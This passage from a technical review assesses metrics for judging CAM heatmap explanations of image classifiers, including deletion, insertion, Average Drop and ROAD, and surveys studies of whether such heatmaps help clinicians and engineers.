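A deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting where the heatmap values are highest, and records the network's confidence after each step. Confidence falls early if the heatmap highlights the pixels the network used. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of pixels removed, so a lower score is better. Suppose a network's confidence that a photograph shows a hen is 0.9. With one heatmap, confidence falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 as each quarter of the pixels is removed, which gives a score of about 0.21. With another, it falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which gives a worse score of about 0.51.

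An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. A larger area under the confidence curve is better, because the model's confidence should recover quickly if the ranking is accurate.

Both tests share a weakness with Score-CAM because they require the network to classify images unlike any in its training set. Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping*, try to limit this by replacing patches of the image with a heavily blurred copy. They also measure the change from the starting confidence, so higher scores are better in both tests. Papers differ in what they replace patches with and in whether higher scores are better, so readers should compare scores only within one paper.

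### Average Drop and the map of all ones

Average Drop needs only one altered image per heatmap. It multiplies every pixel by the heatmap's value there, so bright areas stay visible and dark areas fade out. If y is the network's confidence for the original image and h its confidence for the masked one, the drop is

max(0, y − h) / y,

averaged over all images. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is a drop of 25 per cent, and lower is better. A companion measure, Average Increase, is the share of images for which masking raises the confidence.

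A heatmap with the value 1 at every pixel gets a perfect Average Drop score, although it contains no information. Multiplying the image by 1 leaves it unchanged, so the model's confidence does not drop. Average Drop also hardly penalises real heatmaps that cover too much, because brightening an irrelevant area of the heatmap reveals more of the original photograph, which seldom lowers the confidence.

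### ADCC, ROAD and ARCC

ADCC combines Average Drop with two other measures to exclude such maps. Complexity is the map's average brightness. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map that the same method makes from the masked image. ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, 1 − complexity and 1 − Average Drop, so it is low if any of the three is low. The map of all ones has a complexity of 1, so its ADCC is zero.

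Domeniconi and colleagues found a trivial map that ADCC doesn't catch. It has the value 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels, which are 0 and 1 so that rescaling leaves the map as it is. Multiplying a photograph by this map merely halves its brightness, and networks can often still recognise the object. Suppose the confidence drops by 10 per cent. The map never changes, so its coherency is 1, and its complexity is 0.5. Its ADCC is then

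3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9) = 0.73.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, this map scored about as well as real heatmaps on both Average Drop and ADCC.

ROAD, short for "Remove and Debias", runs the deletion test in both directions. It removes 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the pixels, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and fills the gaps with a blend of the surrounding pixels and some noise. The score is the network's confidence without the lowest-ranked pixels minus its confidence without the highest-ranked ones, averaged over the four percentages. A map with an uninformative ranking scores close to zero, because removing pixels from either end changes the confidence by about the same amount.

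Domeniconi and colleagues replaced Average Drop with ROAD in the harmonic mean and called the result ARCC. If the trivial map has a ROAD score of 0.02, its ARCC is 3 / (1 + 2 + 50) = 0.06. ROAD depends only on the order of the pixels, but ARCC also depends on their values. When the researchers raised every value of a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of one eighth, nearly the whole map became bright but the order stayed the same. ROAD remained at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

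A method can score well on compactness and consistency without being faithful to the model, for example by highlighting the same small corner of every image. Anyone who reports ARCC should therefore report its ROAD part separately.

### Randomising the network's weights

Julius Adebayo and colleagues published the best-known sanity check for heatmaps in 2018. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and made new heatmaps at each stage. A map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. Several popular methods kept producing much the same map, in effect an outline of the object's edges. Grad-CAM passed this check, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues note.

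The check can show that a method is bad. For example, Eigen-CAM would fail the first step at ResNet-50's last stage because its map does not use the weights of the final linear layer. But passing does not show that a method is good, because a method that responds to the weights in the wrong way would still pass. Grad-CAM responds in the wrong way on some networks, as the experiment with a partly blinded network shows.

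### Shapes on uninformative backgrounds

Domeniconi and colleagues also tested the metrics themselves. They drew circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Each shape had a random colour, size, angle and position, and all six classes used the same range of backgrounds, so the background did not indicate the class. The four networks were right about 99 per cent of the time on test images with different backgrounds from the training images. The researchers could therefore take the shape's pixels as the true map.

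One study made heatmaps with ten methods and measured how closely each heatmap resembled the true map. It then tested how well metrics computed without the true map agreed with that measurement. ARCC had the highest correlation and Average Drop the lowest. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD were about equal and Average Drop again came last.

The case against Average Drop is strong, because the result fits the metric's arithmetic and appeared on both collections. There is weaker support for choosing ARCC over ROAD. Domeniconi and colleagues designed both ARCC and the shape test, and many of the shapes are very small, which favors a metric that gives higher scores to compact maps. The true map also depends on an assumption about which parts of the image the network uses. A classifier might tell a triangle from a square by one corner, and a heatmap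 that correctly showed only this corner would get a lower score. All the CAM methods used the shallowest stage, so the experiment doesn't show how well the metrics rank ordinary last-layer maps.

### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues restricted a network so that they knew which part of the image it could not use. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, which left a final grid of 14 by 14 cells, and fixed at zero every weight connecting the grid's bottom nine rows to the first fully connected layer. Convolutions carry some information upwards, so only the lowest 54 rows of pixels, 24 per cent of the image, had no influence on the output. After training on ImageNet, the restricted network's first guess was right for 66.5 per cent of validation images, compared with 71.5 per cent without the restriction.

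The researchers then made 100 composite images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the unusable strip. They made a second set of 100 by prompting an image generator for one animal stacked on another. For each heatmap, they took the square root of the sum of squared brightness values in the strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map.

| Method | Composites | Generated images |
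|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

A uniform map would score about 49 per cent on this measure, the square root of 0.24. Most methods did much better than that but still placed visible heat on an animal that the network could not use. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM did only slightly better than Grad-CAM, even though they require extra passes through the network.

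A low Average Drop does not guarantee that a method avoids highlighting regions the model cannot use. Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights that keep the class score of the masked image as high as possible, which is nearly what Average Drop measures. The researchers tuned it until its Average Drop was low, but it still put more heat in the unusable strip than any other method except Eigen-CAM, which ignores the class.

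The fault comes from giving a whole feature map a single weight, as in the paper's proof for an untrained network. It cannot occur at ResNet-50's last stage, because the pooling step there gives every cell of a feature map equal weight.

Despite HiResCAM's perfect score, its maps were dark over pixels that affected the network's output. The dark area covered the lowest 61 per cent of the image, but only the lowest 24 per cent had no effect on the output. The pixels in between affected it through the cells above them. A reader who took the dark area for unused evidence would be wrong about more than a third of the image.

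### Whether rankings carry over to other networks

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, workshop paper, 2026) compared 11 methods on ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP's image encoder, a similar transformer trained to match pictures to captions. The study used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten collections of small medical images, from CT slices to skin lesions, and included only images that the network being tested classified correctly. Grad-CAM was the only CAM method, and most of the others trace gradients back to the pixels.

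Each method's overall score was its average rank on six metrics: insertion, deletion, infidelity, sensitivity, PIC and AIC. Infidelity compares the change in output that a heatmap predicts with the actual change when noise is added. Sensitivity measures how much the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly. PIC and AIC restore the highlighted regions of a blurred image and record the network's confidence and whether its answer is correct.

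The top-ranked method differed for each network. SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the image, came first on ResNet-50 but near the bottom on ViT-Base. Grad-CAM came first on ViT-Base, second on CLIP and fourth on ResNet-50. Occlusion, which covers one square of the image at a time, came first on CLIP. Grad-CAM ranked lower on CT images with ResNet-50, where its average rank was 7.78 out of 11.

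In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, presented in 2024, Klein, Lüth and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion from a larger benchmark, LATEC. They found that the rankings of explanation methods mostly carried over between networks and datasets, although CAM methods were one of two exceptions. They suggest that the last layer's features may not have the same meaning in different networks. LATEC covers 17 methods and 20 metrics (11 for faithfulness, six for robustness and three for complexity). For ordinary images, they used ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and the transformer DeiT on ImageNet, aerial photographs and retinal scans.

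The two benchmarks therefore agree on the methods that matter here. A good result for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 is weak evidence that it will do well on a transformer. In *The Weighting Game*, Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022) ran a localization test that measured the share of a heatmap's total brightness falling on the labelled object. Grad-CAM scored higher than Ablation-CAM on ResNet-50 (30.5 against 21.1 per cent) but lower on the transformer Swin-T (14.6 against 22.2 per cent).

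### Whether the metrics agree

The same heatmaps can score well on one metric and badly on another. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of the 11 methods in Kowsar and colleagues' benchmark, 0.630, and the worst deletion score, 0.165. Its smooth patches restore a recognisable piece of the object at once, which helps with insertion. A method that picks out scattered pixels can do well on deletion because small holes all over an object disrupt the network quickly. Both tests are meant to measure faithfulness, but their scores also depend on the shape of the highlighted area.

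Averaging ranks does not settle such conflicts. Based on the scores in the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Grad-CAM ranks first, eleventh, first, first, third and tenth on the six metrics for ResNet-50. Its average rank is therefore 4.5, but the main paper lists 2.67. PIC and AIC also have identical values throughout the ImageNet results, although their definitions differ, so the average counts one measurement twice. Counting it once would change Grad-CAM's average from 4.5 to 5.2.

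Ranks also magnify tiny differences. On ResNet-50, infidelity ranged only from 0.075 to 0.090 across all methods, while sensitivity ranged from 0 to 0.773, yet ranking spread the methods over 11 places on both metrics. The medical results for ResNet-50 need even more caution because, according to the supplement, the network assigned practically every test image to one class on two of the ten collections. For an engineer, the benchmark is useful as evidence that the choice of method depends on the network, but its exact order of methods is not reliable.

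For each method, Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks from different metrics were closer together than random ranks would be. For the faithfulness metrics, this was true in 56 per cent of the combinations of network and image collection with Grad-CAM, but in only 11 per cent with Score-CAM. Score-CAM ranked first of 17 methods on a test that removes whole segments of the image, and sixteenth on one that checks whether images with similar explanations get the same prediction. A paper that reports only one or two metrics could therefore make Score-CAM look like the best method or nearly the worst.

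Metrics that agree with each other can also be flawed. The three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but they ranked most CAM heatmaps as more complex than maps of scattered pixels. The metrics treat every pixel separately, so a single compact patch counts as complex if it covers many pixels. Klein and colleagues consider this a fault in the metrics and recommend studies with people instead.

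### Whether Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM earn their extra cost

Score-CAM can take more than a hundred times as long as Grad-CAM, so its maps should be clearly better to justify the extra time. The fairest evidence comes from papers that ran the methods on the same network and layer. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues did so on the 3,925 validation images of Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Sahar, Madni and colleagues, 2026) used 500 ImageNet photographs. Both teams were promoting a new method, but neither had an obvious reason to favor one older method over another.

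| Network and test | Better if | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Ablation-CAM | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, deletion | higher | 0.608 | 0.602 | 0.605 | Luque-Cerpa and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, insertion | higher | 0.544 | 0.535 | 0.540 | Luque-Cerpa and colleagues |
| VGG-16, deletion | higher | 0.334 | 0.339 | 0.352 | Luque-Cerpa and colleagues |
| VGG-16, insertion | higher | 0.096 | 0.142 | 0.116 | Luque-Cerpa and colleagues |
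| ResNet-50, deletion | lower | 0.093 | 0.116 | not tested | Sahar and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, insertion | higher | 0.508 | 0.523 | not tested | Sahar and colleagues |
| DenseNet-121, deletion | lower | 0.097 | 0.233 | not tested | Sahar and colleagues |
| DenseNet-121, insertion | higher | 0.517 | 0.471 | not tested | Sahar and colleagues |

On ResNet-50, Score-CAM beats Grad-CAM in only one of four comparisons, and the 0.015 difference is about the margin of error. On a ResNet-50 that classifies flowers, Score-CAM beat Grad-CAM on both insertion (0.545 to 0.513, higher is better) and deletion (0.226 to 0.259, lower is better), so it can help on particular data. On DenseNet-121 it was clearly worse. LATEC's averages also show no general advantage for Score-CAM. Its mean rank for faithfulness was about the same as Grad-CAM's (7.9 to 8.0), and its mean rank for robustness was worse (10.5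 to 6.5).

VGG-16 is the main exception. Score-CAM's insertion score there was about 50% higher than Grad-CAM's, and Ablation-CAM did best of the three on deletion. This is plausible because several non-linear layers follow VGG-16's last feature maps, and a gradient may describe those layers poorly. Even so, which of the slow methods is worth the extra computing time depends on the metric.

Ablation-CAM's poor localization on ResNet-50 in Raatikainen and Rahtu's test may partly be an artefact of which classes they mapped. They made a map for every labelled class in a photograph, including classes the network may have missed. Such classes can have negative scores, which reverse the sign of Ablation-CAM's weights. Ablation-CAM did worst on small objects, which are easy to miss, scoring 4.7 per cent against Grad-CAM's 11.9.

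For ResNet-50 at its usual target layer, the evidence doesn't justify the computation Score-CAM requires. Ablation-CAM's weights take almost no computation at that layer, but they don't consistently improve the maps either. On a network with several fully connected layers, a team has reason to try both methods on a few hundred of its own images before using them at scale.

### ADAPT-CAM

Sahar and colleagues' own method, ADAPT-CAM, is gradient-based and needs one more backward pass than Grad-CAM. It lowers the weight of channels whose gradients change quickly around the current activations, because such gradients are less reliable. It also emphasises cells that stand out from their neighbours and fades out less important channels. ADAPT-CAM estimates most of its settings separately for each image.

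On ResNet-50, ADAPT-CAM scored 0.530 on insertion, close to Score-CAM's 0.523, and 0.084 on deletion, close to Eigen-CAM's 0.088. Eigen-CAM came second on deletion even though it gives the same map for every class, which is a reason to doubt that test. ADAPT-CAM's large gains were in Average Increase and Average Drop, where it had 19.1 per cent and the next best method had 41.2 per cent. Both measures can improve when a map covers more of the image, and the paper's comparison does not measure how much each map covers. An independent test with ROAD would be more informative.

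The transformer results are harder to interpret. Sahar and colleagues took the patch tokens from the output of the final block, where every gradient should be zero in a standard ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM's scores on that network, 0.628 for insertion and 0.585 for deletion, are so close that the order in which pixels were inserted or deleted hardly mattered. ADAPT-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM may therefore reflect an unsuitable layer.

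### Searching for a formula that scores well

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues turned the usual procedure round. Instead of designing a formula for the channel weights and then testing it, their program SyCAM starts from a metric and searches for a formula that does well on it:

1. Start with a few ingredients: Grad-CAM's weights, versions that keep only the largest 5, 10, 20 or 50 of them, Score-CAM's masked-image scores and Ablation-CAM's weights.
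2. Combine them by adding, multiplying or setting negative values to zero.
3. Discard any formula that gets the same score as an earlier one on ten sample images.
4. Test the rest on 100 images, then 1,000, then the full set, and drop each formula as soon as it fails to beat the best so far.

Three rounds of combining produce more than 1,000 formulas, and a fourth would produce over a million, so the program stops after a fixed time, usually 24 hours.

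The search selects whatever scores well on the chosen metric. The researchers ran it twice to minimise Average Drop on VGG-16, where Grad-CAM scored 30.4 per cent. The search limited to gradient-based ingredients ended at Grad-CAM with its negative weights removed (20.5). The search with all the ingredients reached Score-CAM (16.2) and finally the sum of Score-CAM's and Ablation-CAM's weights (15.6). Removing negative weights can only add heat to a map, so part of the improvement may come from broader maps, which Average Drop does not penalise, rather than more faithful ones.

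When SyCAM searched for formulas that score well on deletion or insertion, it often returned an existing method, such as Grad-CAM for insertion on ResNet-50 and Score-CAM for insertion on VGG-16. For deletion on ResNet-50, it improved the score from 0.6075 to 0.6079. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues report these scores on the same images that guided the search, so the best of a thousand formulas may have gained that much by luck. They also searched for a separate formula for each class, which leaves only about 390 images per search and makes a lucky result more likely. A team that uses SyCAM should keep a second set of images for the final comparison and score the winning formula on a metric that the search didn't use.

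The choice of metric matters even more than the sample. In another experiment, SyCAM searched for formulas whose maps overlapped with the infected areas experts had marked on 2,913 chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. One winning formula raised Grad-CAM's weights to the fifth power, which increased the share of heat inside the marks from 15.7 to 16.1 per cent. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues describe this as adding expert knowledge to the heatmaps. But if a classifier relied on a metal token in the corner, this search would favour formulas that draw heat away from the token, making the maps look more medically sensible while hiding the fault an engineer or auditor needs to find.

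### Why this class rather than that one

All these tests concern one class at a time, but people often want to know why the network chose one class over a similar one. A map for "hen" may highlight the whole bird, most of which would also count as evidence for "duck". Finer-CAM, a method from 2025, addresses this by explaining the difference between class scores. It starts the backward pass from

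y_hen − γ × y_duck,

where γ sets how much of the rival's evidence to subtract. With Grad-CAM's weights, the result before the ReLU is simply the map for "hen" minus γ times the map for "duck". Suppose the cells over the body, beak and feet have values of 5, 3 and 2 for "hen" and 5, 1 and 0 for "duck". With γ = 1 the difference is 0, 2 and 2, so the body disappears and the beak and feet remain. With γ = 0.6 it is 2, 2.4 and 2, which keeps some of the shared evidence.

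The subtraction needs no extra passes through the network, but a region can now be bright because it lowers the duck score, even if it doesn't raise the hen score. A viewer should therefore name both classes next to the map.

The test also has to match the question. The map for γ = 1 would score poorly on an ordinary deletion test, because it leaves the body dark even though the body also supports "hen". A fairer test removes the highlighted pixels and measures how much the gap between the two class scores shrinks.

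## Studies of people using heatmaps

A heatmap can score well on faithfulness tests without helping the person who reads it. Researchers measure usefulness by giving people heatmaps and a task, such as predicting a classifier's mistakes or diagnosing a patient. Many also ask participants how much they trust or like the maps, and these ratings are often more favourable than participants' performance on the task.

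### The first Grad-CAM experiments

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two experiments with online workers when they introduced Grad-CAM. The workers saw Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the heatmap by pixel-level gradients, so neither experiment tested the plain heatmap that most people use now.

In one experiment, 43 workers saw visualizations of photographs that each contained two kinds of object, and had to say which of the two each visualization explained. They were right 61.2 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4 per cent with Guided Backpropagation, which produces the same pixel-level picture without the Grad-CAM heatmap. The heatmap therefore helped workers identify the class, but they were still wrong almost 40 per cent of the time.

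In the other experiment, on trust, 54 workers saw a visualization from AlexNet and one from VGG-16, the more accurate network, and judged which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, VGG-16's average advantage was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

Selvaraju and colleagues measured "trust" by asking people to pick the better of two networks. They used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so they could not test whether a heatmap helps people notice a wrong prediction. A radiologist usually has one network and needs to know whether to believe its prediction for a particular image.

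### Trust, performance and metrics compared

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map*, compared ratings, performance and mathematical metrics for the same explanations. Their 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology, a group that may one day assess AI models at work. Each participant saw explanations of ResNet-50 from one method: Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, or LIME, which alters parts of the image to find the segments that matter most.

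For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants studied three photographs with their heatmaps. They then estimated how often the network classified photographs of that class correctly, and predicted which of six other photographs it would get right.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
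| Average error in estimating the network's accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Metrics on which the method came first | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

The three kinds of evidence gave different results. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The Grad-CAM group estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than both other groups. It also judged single photographs better than the LIME group, but its lead over the Guided Backpropagation group was not significant. Guided Backpropagation did best on the metrics.

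Grad-CAM's advantage was small, two or three points on an error of about 20. The display may explain part of it. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's photograph was faint and Guided Backpropagation had no background, though all groups also saw the original photograph above the map. No group worked without maps, so the experiment can't show how much any of the three methods helped.

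Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit audits, where faithfulness matters most, but they call the evidence inconclusive. There is strong reason to doubt the suggestion, because Selvaraju and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation produces nearly identical pictures for different classes. A method can therefore score best on most of these metrics without showing why the network chose one class over another.

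The researchers also tested whether participants did better on classes whose maps had better scores. Participants estimated the network's accuracy better on classes with better deletion scores for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, and on classes with a larger share of heat on the labelled object for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. On several other metrics, participants did better when the maps scored worse. With Grad-CAM and LIME, for example, they did better when the maps were less stable under small changes to the image. Each metric had only 12 values per method, one for each class, so a few unusually easy classes could have produced such patterns. The results support Kares and colleagues' conclusion that these metrics can't replace studies with people.

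### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared heatmaps with outlines drawn by radiologists. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree. The researchers released part of the data as CheXlocalize.

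The study tested seven explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, and measured localization by overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area shared by two outlines divided by the total area they cover. The hit rate is how often the heatmap's brightest pixel, or the point a radiologist chose as most representative, falls inside the reference outline.

Grad-CAM on the network DenseNet-121 generally did best, but its overlap was on average 26.6 per cent worse than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4 per cent worse. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2 per cent. Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes. Saporta and colleagues suspect that the map's coarse grid is the cause, since the software stretches 14 by 14 cells over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. On one finding, consolidation (lung tissue filled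 with fluid or other material), Grad-CAM's overlap was 56.1 per cent better than the radiologists'.

A classifier can recognise a finding well even if its heatmap locates it badly. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the model had an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmap's brightest pixel fell on the device in only 35.7 per cent of cases. Like other localization tests, this one can't show whether the error came from the model or the heatmap.

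Localization tended to be better when the model was more confident, but the relation was weak (a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings). A radiologist can't assume that the bright area is in the right place just because the model is confident. The radiologists in this study drew outlines and did not use the heatmaps to make a diagnosis, so other experiments are needed to test whether the maps help with diagnosis.

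### Whether heatmaps improve diagnosis

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Grad-CAM was the most common method, with 20 studies. Clinicians' opinions were mostly favourable. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) counted the heatmap among the most essential features of such a system.

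The review also reports positive effects on diagnostic decisions in 23 of 34 studies, but this figure overstates the effect of the explanations because some studies compared clinicians who had both a prediction and an explanation with clinicians who had neither. In one study that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with its predictions, and 88.5 per cent with predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant, and 31 per cent of the changes that the heatmaps prompted were wrong.

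Two other studies in the review found no benefit. In one, 16 orthopaedists were no more accurate when they saw coloured heatmaps along with the AI's predictions. In the other, 45 physicians in an emergency department received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays while working on COVID-19, and did not change their diagnoses. The second study tested the whole system in routine work, so an artificial task can't explain its result.

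In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM and then again with it. With the heatmaps, their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and they read about 25 per cent faster. However, they had already seen every image once, so practice and memory could explain part of both gains.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, separated the heatmap from the prediction by showing the heatmap first. Forty radiographers and 54 students looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. Each received three examinations from a set of 21. They gave an answer after seeing the plain image, another after seeing a heatmap, and a last one after seeing the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The researchers deliberately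 chose a weak model, which was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

| Cases | No AI | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI correct | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

The heatmap alone brought no improvement, even when the AI was correct. On examinations with an abnormality, it significantly reduced average accuracy across the two groups, from 65.9 to 57.6 per cent. Students' accuracy on these examinations fell from 63.3 to 50.7 per cent. After seeing a heatmap, students changed their minds on 23.5 per cent of answers, compared with 14.3 per cent for radiographers.

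The order of the display may explain some of the harm, because participants saw the bright area before they knew which diagnosis it supported. Many participants also used a mobile phone, and only nine of the 21 examinations contained an abnormality. The study is good evidence against showing a heatmap without the class it explains, but weaker evidence about how heatmaps affect a radiologist at a proper workstation with an accurate model.

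### Reliance on wrong predictions

People tend to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which this bias was strong even without heatmaps. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

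In the largest experiment that Ud Din and colleagues describe, heatmaps did not reduce radiologists' reliance on wrong AI suggestions, although a heatmap might be expected to help by showing that the model used the wrong part of the image. The experiment covered 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, and heatmaps combined with numerical attributes did not reduce this reliance either. It used hand-designed explanations, so it tested heatmaps as a format and not a particular CAM method. In an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe, which may partly explain the result.

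Showing more detail can also reduce accuracy. In a breast cancer study, 28 clinicians were less accurate when they received maps of the tumour's location than when they received only the AI's prediction with its confidence.

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) offers hints that heatmaps help clinicians who identify genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. After a wrong AI prediction, average confidence fell by 0.154 among clinicians who also saw heatmaps and by 0.056 among those who saw only the prediction. After a correct prediction, it rose by 0.409 with heatmaps and 0.296 without. Both differences favor heatmaps, but the standard errors were large, so a bigger study is needed.

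Giving readers a rule for judging the maps might help too. In *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* (2025), researchers told six radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heat lay beyond the tumour's edge or the map was mostly blue. But heat from a coarse grid can spill over the edge even when the model used the tumour, so a team would have to check how often that happens before teaching readers the rule.

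Ud Din and colleagues found more promising results for explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives, though the studies were small. Ten clinicians made more accurate diagnoses when they saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, and 16 others improved from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent when they saw similar earlier cases. A viewer could show class activation maps for two competing diagnoses side by side, similar to the first approach, but someone would still have to test whether this reduces reliance on wrong predictions.

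### Finding an unexpected fault

Engineers often use heatmaps to look for a cue that a classifier should ignore. Selvaraju and colleagues did this with a VGG-16 network they had trained to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images per class from a search engine. It did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82 per cent accuracy on a separate test set. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles, and it mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the training images, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the numbers of men and women in the training images, accuracy on the test set rose to 90 per cent.

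The researchers read these maps themselves and could check their suspicion against the training images. Someone with only the maps would have seen faces highlighted, a natural place to find evidence in a picture of a person. The example shows that heatmaps can lead an informed engineer to suspect a fault, but it doesn't show how often engineers would find one.

In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues examined the harder case in which the person checking the model doesn't know what cue to look for. They trained networks to rely on planted cues and tested whether explanations revealed this. The methods they tested were ineffective for unknown cues, especially a blurred background. A blur has no obvious location for a heatmap to highlight, much like the evidence of the hospital system spread across the X-rays in Zech and colleagues' study. Heatmaps also sometimes indicated that a network relied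 on a cue when it did not.

Even a visible sign of the fault may not be enough. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested hospital clinicians using models, some of them deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, the trial randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The clinicians judged nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure.

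*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the researchers' own university, the University of Michigan, reports that biased models seriously reduced clinicians' accuracy and that explanations did not help them recover. These explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. With a standard model and its explanations, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points, but this gain includes the effect of the model's predictions as well as the explanations.

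These clinicians were trying to diagnose patients rather than inspect a model, so engineers might do better with heatmaps. The graduates in Kares and colleagues' study are the closest substitute for engineers, but they were asked to predict how often a network would be right, not to find out what was wrong with it. None of these experiments gave working engineers a faulty classifier and measured whether heatmaps helped them find the fault.

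### Colour and display

*See What I Mean* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the colours of a heatmap affect its readers. Of the 455 online participants, 78 reported impaired vision, mostly colour blindness. Each participant judged 16 predictions with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. The heatmaps came in three colour schemes: BWR (blue through white to red), the similar Coolwarm, and Cividis, which was designed for people with colour vision deficiency.

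Participants judged whether the AI's prediction was correct. They were right 51.4 per cent of the time, close to guessing, and the heatmap colours made no significant difference. Based on the average recall and specificity, they seem to have accepted about 70 per cent of the correct predictions and 67 per cent of the wrong ones. Their confidence nevertheless averaged 73 per cent.

The colour schemes were related to how participants felt about the task. With all three schemes, participants with impaired vision reported lower confidence, more effort and less efficiency than the other participants. Labarta and colleagues measured each gap on a scale from 0, meaning no difference between the groups, to 1, meaning complete separation.

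| Colour scheme | Gap in confidence | Gap in effort | Gap in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWR | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Cividis had larger gaps than BWR, although it was designed to be accessible. This difference may be partly due to chance. Labarta and colleagues list all 455 participants for each scheme, but the p-values for Cividis and Coolwarm fit a sample of little more than 100, which would include only about 20 people with impaired vision. The study is good reason for a provider to test a display with visually impaired readers, but it isn't enough evidence to choose BWR over Cividis.

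### What the experiments varied

Few experiments with people compared CAM methods with each other, and almost none compared target layers.

| Study | Readers | What the researchers varied | Target layer varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
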